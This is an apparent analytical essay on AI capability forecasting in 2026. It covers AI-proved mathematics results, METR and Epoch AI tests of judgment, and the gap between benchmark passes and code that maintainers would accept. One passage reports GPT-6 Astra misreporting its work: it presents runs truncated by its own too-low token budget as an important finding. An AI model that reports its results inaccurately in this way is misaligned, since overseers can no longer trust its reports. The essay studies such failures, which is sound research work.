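She was much less impressed by the writing. The paper relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule this out, and she found it impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra, OpenAI's public model, what the new code was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. The model had also proved the main consequences, including the one about dividing a network, without relying on the conjecture.

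The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results yet. So the Lean proof is good evidence that the conjecture is true, but the evidence that the proof is original comes from an expert's first reading. Moshkovitz was unusually well placed to judge, though, because she knew what people had already tried. Human experts also still had new ideas. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of the proof spread in September.

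### A counterexample in five pages

The invariant subspace problem was solved in a very different way. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into another vector and respects addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of the subspace's vectors inside it. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero.

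The shift operator moves an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero in front. The lists that start with zero form an invariant subspace, because shifting one of them gives another list that starts with zero. Mathematicians had already built operators with no invariant subspace in more general spaces, which have lengths but not angles. Whether such an operator exists on a Hilbert space remained an open question for decades.

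On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, found by an internal Claude model. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reports that the paper is five pages long. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the site rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which matters because counterexamples on more general Banach spaces were already known.

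Here the model had to find one object and show that it has the right property, and it could learn from human examples from a neighbouring problem. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had to cover a whole class of puzzles. Other results in 2026 varied as much. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, and the proof took more than 250,000 pages. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the behaviour of fluids, in September.

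### How much of mathematics this covers

Famous cases can mislead, because companies announce their successes and rarely their failures. A list of problems compiled independently of their announcements helps with this. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The recent rate is therefore at least 68 times the average for those 34 years.

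Mention counts measure attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty. A problem can be famous because it is easy to state or because many other results depend on it. But 32 of the top 100 is far too many to attribute to luck on a few problems.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and about a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's October release has nearly the same share as the AI results, with 78 counterexamples among its 372 problems (21%).

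Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, which means it published results on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 counting the failures, much less than a mathematician's annual salary. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

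*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from giving a single prompt to a single agent, which suggests little human guidance. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much help the other prompts contained.

### Do models only recombine known methods?

AI's earliest successes on open problems relied mostly on existing results. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that already existed. AI then helped to mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved. According to Scientific American, most of this help was literature search, and many other solutions combined existing theorems. In at least two cases, a model found an original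 proof with little human input.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved the result within weeks. In July Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* still described even the most impressive AI results as applications of known techniques, and said that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step.

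The October results make the claim harder to defend. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose favourite trick is to replace one type of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model had used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. They drew on his own ideas, but he hadn't seen that those ideas would work on these problems.

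The model also proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for studying prime numbers), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One reader quoted by Leech and colleagues saw "nothing much" original in it. But Ruthenis thought recombination was so hard in large systems precisely because it requires reconciling methods that don't fit together.

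Whether the claim is true depends on what "recombine" means. If it means staying close to solved examples, as Ruthenis's picture of small areas around points in the training data suggests, the 2026 proofs are strong evidence against the claim. Decades of expert attempts had not produced a close example for the Unique Games Conjecture. If it means building a new argument largely out of known parts, the claim may be true of most of these proofs, but also of most proofs by people. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a collection of open problems, said in advance that a solution that adapts known results in new ways would need no caveat, since much mathematical research works like this.

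The narrower claim that models can't invent concepts that reorganise a field could still be true. A list of conjectures to prove or disprove is a poor test of this, because a model gets full marks for any valid proof, even one that nobody finds enlightening. Moshkovitz's code is a new object, but it is too early to know whether mathematicians will use it for anything else. Engineers rarely have to reorganise a field, so this claim matters less for predicting a superhuman coder.

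### What the benchmarks showed beforehand

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, every model scored under 2% on FrontierMath when the benchmark was released in November 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, released in August 2025, scored 13% on Tier 4, and that all models combined had solved only 19% of its problems.

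By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. An audit had found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores probably understated what models could do. In September OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster could have extended this trend to predict that Tier 4 would soon saturate, but not to predict how hard an open problem a model with a perfect score could solve.

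Epoch AI built a collection of open problems, initially 14, to test whether AI could solve them. The mathematicians who contributed the problems guessed that the person best suited to each one would need between one week and ten years for a 50% chance of solving it. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known solutions, but on the open problems themselves, Epoch AI wrote, "the models don't show much promise". Some attempts relied on computer search when the problem probably needed a new concept, and in others the model identified the problem as open and stopped working on it.

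Other evidence from the first half of 2026 gave a similar impression. In February, 11 mathematicians set AI ten problems in the First Proof challenge, and no model came close to solving them all. Scientific American concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI was finding publishable results but had made no world-beating breakthrough. In June, four months before OpenAI's release, the best model scored 6 out of 10 on a second set of First Proof problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) compared this score unfavourably with the performance of top mathematicians.

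| When | Test | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | FrontierMath | under 2% |
| Autumn 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% |
| Early 2026 | Epoch AI's first 14 open problems | none solved |
| June 2026 | First Proof, second set | 6 of 10 |
| June 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | about 88% |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 98% |
| September 2026 | 68 open Erdős problems, $300 each | 3% |

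The last two rows are both for GPT-6 Astra. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 of the most interesting and difficult open Erdős problems, with $300 to spend on each problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. A forecaster who took Astra's 98% on Tier 4 to mean that it could do research mathematics would have greatly overestimated what it could do on that budget.

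But a forecaster who took the 3% as a sign of a lasting barrier would have done worse. By 29 October, people, AI or both had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* results page. The benchmark had tested public models, while OpenAI's October results came from a stronger internal model.

Someone in the earlier debates had suggested finding abilities that AI lacks by looking for benchmarks where scores stay near zero. These two collections were such benchmarks, at least for a while. But scores that stay at zero give no trend to extrapolate, even if models are getting steadily closer to a solution.

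METR's trend wouldn't have helped much either. A forecaster could have treated a three-year open problem as a 6,000-hour task, even though open problems have no measured length. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach 50% success on such tasks around the start of 2029. But models had already solved problems that had occupied experts for more than three years. A model that can try 4,000 hard problems can solve some of them with a success rate below 50%.

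Informed judgment predicted this progress somewhat better than benchmark scores did. When Epoch AI launched its collection, it thought AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, and that giving models much more time to think would be important. Even so, in an interview around that time, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could *ever* solve a Millennium Prize problem. Before the end of the year, AI had helped solve two, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

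### From proofs to software

These results should make forecasters more willing to expect original solutions to coding tasks that have a clear statement and a reliable check, such as making a program faster without changing its output or finding an algorithm that meets a stated memory limit. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) contains 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including new ways to multiply matrices and match pairs in a network.

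The skill may also carry over further, because long proofs require a form of research taste. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, but not that it is useful. In a 100-page proof, a model has to choose which intermediate results to aim for long before it is clear whether they will help. Epoch AI hoped its open problems would help track this taste, but it also warned that mathematics might turn out to be unusually easy for AI, as chess and Go were, because it is so formal.

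Most software work starts from a question much less complete than a conjecture. The formal statement of the result about the zeta function is nine lines long, and the proof is 199 pages. Mathematicians had long agreed on the question and knew that the answer would matter. An engineer may be asked to "make it easier for customers to return things" and has to find out what the customers, the warehouse and the accountants each need. If the engineer misunderstands those needs, a program that meets its specification exactly will still be the wrong program.

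Mathematics has a small version of the same problem. SiliconANGLE points out that somebody must still confirm that a formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. Even specialists find this difficult. By September 2026 Epoch AI had removed five problems from its collection: two because the checking program would have missed too many correct solutions, one because a solution might have been too large to check, and two because they weren't important enough. Epoch AI had paid mathematicians to write these problems carefully, and each had a far more precise goal than most software projects.

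A reliable check also makes failed attempts easy to discard. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish the 9% with results. A company choosing an architecture that must last five years has no such check, so more proposals help only if someone can recognise a good one.

A proof also only needs to be valid, whereas a program has to be clear enough for other people to keep changing it. The Unique Games paper settles the conjecture even if it is as badly written as Moshkovitz found it, but code written like that would make every later change slower and riskier. This difference may shrink if AI agents also maintain the code, since Astra could already navigate the paper better than an expert could. But those agents would still need to understand why the code was written that way, and a checker that only accepts or rejects code doesn't reward the first agent for making that clear.

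An original result can be correct and still not be worth using. OpenAI's model found a way to compute the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, in fewer steps than n log n, the best known since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new running time as about n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that exponent reduces the work by about a third of a trillionth, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy it, though he thinks the ideas in these papers will eventually have practical uses. Mathematicians can reasonably celebrate the result, but replacing a well-tested library with it would be a bad engineering decision that a proof checker would not detect.

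## METR's and Epoch AI's tests of judgment, November 2026

No proof checker can grade judgment, so researchers testing it have to grade a model's work themselves. METR and Epoch AI both published such tests in November 2026. METR's tests are about automating AI research, and Epoch AI's are about the everyday work of its staff.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of 20 November included several tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes two of them.

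In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation measures an ability that somebody needs to know about, and it leaves a model no easy way to cheat. A design that looks sensible on paper can still fail, and its faults often appear only after several models have attempted the tasks. Experts regularly miss such faults, as the faulty tasks in METR's own set and in FrontierMath showed. METR's researchers were predicting how well each design would work, so their scores are also judgments.

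In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning but doesn't require it to produce any. On 1 September, METR (2026) reported a similar test of Claude Mythos 5.1, using Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same dataset. The November task probably uses it too.

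If the score measures agreement with human ratings, how far a model falls short depends on how well people agree with one another. A model whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with an expert's is far behind if two experts typically reach 0.9, but nearly as good as a second expert if they typically reach 0.55.

Rating philosophical arguments is similar to what senior engineers do when they review a design. If a colleague argues for splitting a system into two services, the reviewer has to notice unstated assumptions, for example that the two services will rarely need the same data.

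In June, METR (2026) found a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

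By late September METR had tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The evidence that it had improved came mainly from Anthropic and from a restricted version of the contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Because that contest is scored by time, METR's finding does not show whether the new model's judgment had improved as much, less or not at all.

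Judgment tests are also only a small part of METR's evidence. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own, including the rated arguments and an open-ended research and report-writing task called Sunlight.

### Above the bar but not useful

According to press coverage of the evaluation-design task, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This seems to conflict with another reported result, that some newer models, such as Opus 5.5, reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

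Both results can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful. It might clear the bar by being competent and free of serious mistakes, but METR would use it only if it also measured something new and was better than what the staff would have built anyway. Similarly, a company might hire an applicant because of a sample project it would never ship. Alternatively, "borderline" may describe a model's typical score, while "useful" describes individual designs. The first explanation seems more likely, because people rarely adopt a test that only just passes.

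On either explanation, models improved at designing evaluations over the year but had not yet produced one that METR wanted. Opus 5.5 passed the bar, but no design was useful, so a forecaster who reads only one of these results will either overestimate what the model can do for METR or miss the improvement.

The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people succeed. If METR's staff would find one in ten designs by a competent outside researcher useful, a batch of ten such designs would contain no useful ones about 35% of the time. A batch with no useful designs would be much stronger evidence of a weakness if about half of outsiders' designs were useful.

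### Why a handful of tasks gives no trend

Grading time is one reason to share Matt Putz's doubts about trends on hard-to-verify tasks. METR's main task set requires roughly 1,800 runs per model, which a program can score. If a researcher needed two hours to grade each run, grading one model would take 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years.

With few runs, chance can hide even rapid progress. Suppose the share of a model's designs that pass rises from 10% one year to 30% the next. If METR grades ten designs each year, the second batch will do no better than the first about one time in five, and with five designs each year, about one time in three. A doubling time estimated from such results would mostly reflect luck.

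METR's two descriptions, "clearly below" and "borderline above", rank the models but don't show how far apart they are. Two data points would fit steady progress, accelerating progress or a one-time jump.

The graders' standards may also rise over time, which isn't a problem when a program times a training run. Researchers who have read a hundred competent designs may stop being impressed by them, and if they expect more every year, their scores could show no progress even as the models improve.

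Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. His lack of surprise is reasonable, but it doesn't help predict how long the shortfall will last, because both optimists and sceptics expected one in 2026.

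### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI instead gave models the work its employees do. In February, its researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job. AI failed all the tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of this test from October, and Epoch AI published results for newer models on 17 November.

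In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

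Epoch AI graded the results against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. This standard is much closer to an employer's than a typical benchmark's is, because an employer has to find and fix a serious mistake in a report before using the rest.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with about 65% each. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

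| Round | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Share of rubric met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | roughly tied for first | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly tied for first | 65% |

Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. So Epoch AI's results, like METR's, depend on which standard the grader applies. An organisation that would pay a contractor for the analysis could already use the models for it, even though Epoch AI wouldn't accept the same work from an employee.

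#### Most of the rubric, but none of the tasks

A model's rubric score can rise a great deal before the model completes any task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82%, it does so about 2% of the time, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. The number of tasks it completes would stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

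Real requirements aren't equally hard, which could delay the rise. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may reflect success on the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A model that always meets 16 of 20 requirements and always fails the other four scores 80%, but it won't pass until it can meet those four. Going from 82% to 100% could therefore take much longer than going from 65% to 82%.

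The finding that models passed no tasks is also partly due to how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining set will always look difficult. Adding the chart task back with a perfect score would raise the 11-task average only from 65% to 68%, but models would no longer have failed every task.

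### What the models got wrong

On research tasks in the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These failures have different implications for a forecast. Reusing ideas may matter little in ordinary engineering. A developer could fix the reliance on a first attempt by telling the model to write five versions and choose the best, but only if the model can tell which version is best. If each draft has a 20% chance of being good, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five is good. A model that always recognized a good draft would therefore raise its success rate from 20% to 67%, while a model that chose at random would stay at 20% however many drafts it wrote.

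This makes the model's preference for its own output the most worrying of the failures. Ruthenis argued in 2025 that models left alone pick out their good suggestions no more often than chance. Hong's finding is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because a model might favour its own style over a person's and still be able to rank its own five drafts correctly.

The preference would also make judgment harder to train with AI judges, because training would reward resemblance to the judge's own work instead of quality.

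In October, GPT-6 Astra showed weak judgment during ordinary technical work. It was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Nothing had crashed and the numbers were real, so an automatic test that checked whether the program ran and produced a table of results would have passed it. A careful researcher would have found it odd that more than a fifth of the runs returned nothing, opened a few, and seen that they had all stopped at the limit. Models have the technical ability to do this, and Astra would probably have found the fault quickly if somebody had told it there was one, but without that prompt it did not question its own result.

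For a graphic design task, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model drew a graph with too much information to communicate well. Epoch AI's designer made a simple chart from the same request. Each item on Fable's graph may have been accurate and relevant, but the model failed to select among them. Models had similar trouble picking out key findings, as did Mythos 5 in choosing which information to prioritise.

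### Does judgment improve with everything else?

In October, the best models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. METR found the same pattern, and OpenAI reported it for tasks from its own employees. This could mean that judgment is a separate skill that improves slowly, or that it improves in step with coding but started from a lower level.

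The same shortfall in judgment in November 2026 can lead to very different forecasts, depending on how fast judgment improves. Suppose models' judgment is 18 months behind their coding, which is also FutureSearch's median for the gap in working without feedback. Suppose too that a superhuman coder needs judgment as good as models' coding will be in 20 months, about when METR's trend would reach a time horizon of one working year if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. If judgment improves as fast as coding, it reaches that level in 38 months, in early 2030. If it improves a third as fast, it takes 114 months, until mid-2036.

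#### Evidence that they move together

METR's evaluation-design task somewhat supports the second reading. Models went from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year, while their time horizons also grew quickly. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% on Epoch AI's rubric supports that reading too, if the October and November tasks were similar enough to compare. Kwa and colleagues found earlier that models improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones, though a program scored both.

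Slow feedback on its own doesn't seem to prevent fast progress either. In the video game Slay the Spire, a player builds a deck of cards over many battles, and a bad choice of card may not cause a defeat until much later. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, though, the best model wins 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top players.

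The game came out nearly a decade ago, so models may have learned its strategies from players' writing. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at its hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players. This suggests that the model wasn't just repeating old advice. It doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better than the original, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

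Unlike most judgment tasks, though, a game has a clear winner. A developer can also run thousands of games in the time it takes to discover one bad architectural decision. The results therefore suggest that models can learn to make choices whose effects appear late, provided that somebody can eventually score the outcome and repeat the exercise many times. They are weaker evidence about choosing a research direction, which is harder to score and repeat.

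#### Evidence that they come apart

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but their scores for Epoch AI's work were 17 points apart. This favours the first reading, because the two models should have done about equally well if one general ability determined both benchmark scores and performance at the work. In October, too, Fable did better at the work than its index score suggested, with Fable 5.1 matching GPT-6 Astra on the rubric despite scoring three points lower on the index.

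Chance could explain part of the gap. With 11 tasks and one attempt each, as in October, how likely that is depends on how much a model's score on a task varies between attempts. If the typical variation is 15 points, a difference of 17 between two models' averages is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. If it is 25 points, the difference is only 1.6 standard errors, which could plausibly be luck.

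The gap may not be about judgment either, since Epoch AI's average includes design, writing and programming. One model could be ahead because it makes better charts. But the gap does suggest that a company can make its models better at office work in ways that barely affect their scores on Epoch AI's index. If so, judgment might improve as fast as coding at a company that works hard on judgment, and more slowly elsewhere.

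Both readings could also be right about different periods. Coding and judgment could have improved together while developers mainly trained larger models on more text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could then have made coding improve faster, which would fit the speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics. In that case, progress in judgment would not have slowed, but a forecaster who applied the recent coding trend to it would still predict too early a date.

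The tests show that judgment is still improving, but not that it is improving as fast as coding. A forecaster who assumes it is relies mostly on two verbal grades from METR and on the rise in one company's scores within a month. The results are compatible with a delay of 18 months or of several years.

Some of the weaknesses matter more than others for a superhuman coder. A model could meet AI 2027's definition without designing an evaluation that METR wants to use, but not if it made mistakes like Astra's with the token budget. An AI company would expect its best engineer to notice that a fifth of the runs had failed because of the setup, even if somebody else had chosen the experiment.

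## Benchmark scores compared with real software and research work

Epoch AI's staff graded models by whether they could use the models' work without changes. METR had applied the same test to code in August 2025, when it gave an AI agent 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, a standard library for JavaScript and a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, had already done the tasks, taking between 20 minutes and four hours (1.3 hours on average). One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while treating an emoji as one symbol, even if a computer stores it as several.

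### Code that passes its tests

The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with basic tools for editing files and running programs. METR ran the maintainers' tests, which the agent had not been shown, on the agent's code. METR then read 15 attempts, each at a different task, and judged whether a maintainer could merge the code (add it to the project) without substantial extra work. It excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

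The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). None of the 15 attempts were ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

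Every attempt had at least three of these problems. Except for errors in the core function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole task, so the agent might have saved the maintainers time but couldn't have replaced them.

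The sample is very small. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to merge, all four in a sample of four would fall short about 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR made little effort to improve the agent's performance. Instructions written for each project, with good examples, might have led the agent to supply some of the missing documentation and tests.

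The 38% is close to what the benchmark predicted, since Kwa and colleagues had found that the same model succeeded on about half of tasks that take a person an hour. So the logic of these real tasks was not noticeably harder for the agent than the logic of benchmark tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task appeared only when a person read the code. METR thought this might help explain why experienced developers in one trial worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, even though many of their tasks took about an hour.

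### What maintainers would merge

In the August study, METR's researchers had to guess what a maintainer would accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports maintainers' own judgments. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI contributions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

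Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so METR also had them review human contributions and used the results to adjust for noise in their decisions. The figure of one half includes this adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

The Decoder reports that many of the maintainers' rejections were for functional errors rather than style, including code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. A larger set of tests would catch some of these errors, so better benchmarks could close part of the gap without human graders.

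METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer whose code is rejected reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to models from late 2026.

A forecast depends most on whether maintainers are rejecting a smaller share of passing code over time. If they kept rejecting half of it, a model that passed every test would still finish only half of its tasks, however long its benchmark horizon grew. The evidence on this trend is thin. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the study, reports that maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. It adds that acceptance may also have improved more slowly, but describes this finding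 as weaker.

By then SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure even of passing tests. OpenAI had published it in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that it was increasingly contaminated. The tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen both the bug and its fix during training, which would make its score too high. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but audited it in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A broken task can make scores too low by rejecting correct answers. If all the broken tasks did this, a perfect model would score about 70%, and a forecaster might mistake that limit for a slowdown in AI progress.

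### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

An AI company can avoid these problems by looking at how agents perform on the work its own staff give them. OpenAI published such data twice in 2026. For the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), it examined sessions in which members of its research organisation used coding agents, and another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and did not plot any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

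Nobody timed a person doing these tasks, and an AI decided which ones counted as successes. In Epoch AI's test, models ranked their own output above better human work, so an AI judge may be too generous. The tasks include only those that staff chose to hand over and whose outcome the judge could establish, so they probably overrepresent work that is easy to check. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

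OpenAI updated its method for the November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which count only tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

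Agents have improved rapidly. In October, they did better on tasks of four to eight hours than agents in March did on tasks half as long.

An agent may complete a task after a person steps in, so Udinmwen (2026), who reported the same results for TechRadar, is too harsh in describing tasks outside these percentages as failures. In September OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, an unassisted success rate of 35% would mean that over 70% of these tasks eventually succeeded.

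Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern works under direction, and somebody corrects its mistakes. A superhuman coder couldn't rely on this help. AI 2027 requires such a coder to run as 30 agents per engineer, each working 30 times as fast as a human. If the agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take a human four to eight hours, about 20 of them would fail every 8 to 16 minutes, and one engineer would have to deal with all the failures.

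The agents are evidently useful anyway. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

#### Watching a training run and writing core code

Success also depended greatly on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

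Someone monitoring a training run looks for a limited number of known warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the error or a machine that stops responding. Inference code has to be fast, use memory sparingly and work with everything else in a large private system. Changing one part can slow down another, which is the kind of conflict Ruthenis described in AI training.

The difference between verifiable tasks and judgment tasks doesn't fully explain this spread. Much of the work on inference code can be checked fairly well, because an engineer can measure the code's speed and compare its output with the old version's. If agents still fail at three-quarters of this work on their own, the lack of a check can't be the only obstacle. These tasks may simply be longer, and the two percentages aren't adjusted for length. But a superhuman coder would have to write such code, so an average that includes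 a lot of monitoring will make agents look closer to that milestone than they are.

### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this data to challenge forecasts based on METR's trend. He compared the length of tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmarks. His figures for Google came from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

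METR's old tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models well, so Naam estimated these models' time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This kind of conversion uses older models that have both an ECI score and a measured time horizon to calculate how many times longer the horizon gets with each ECI point. A newer model's horizon can then be estimated from its score alone. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours.

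He reports that this figure, 1,602 minutes, is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

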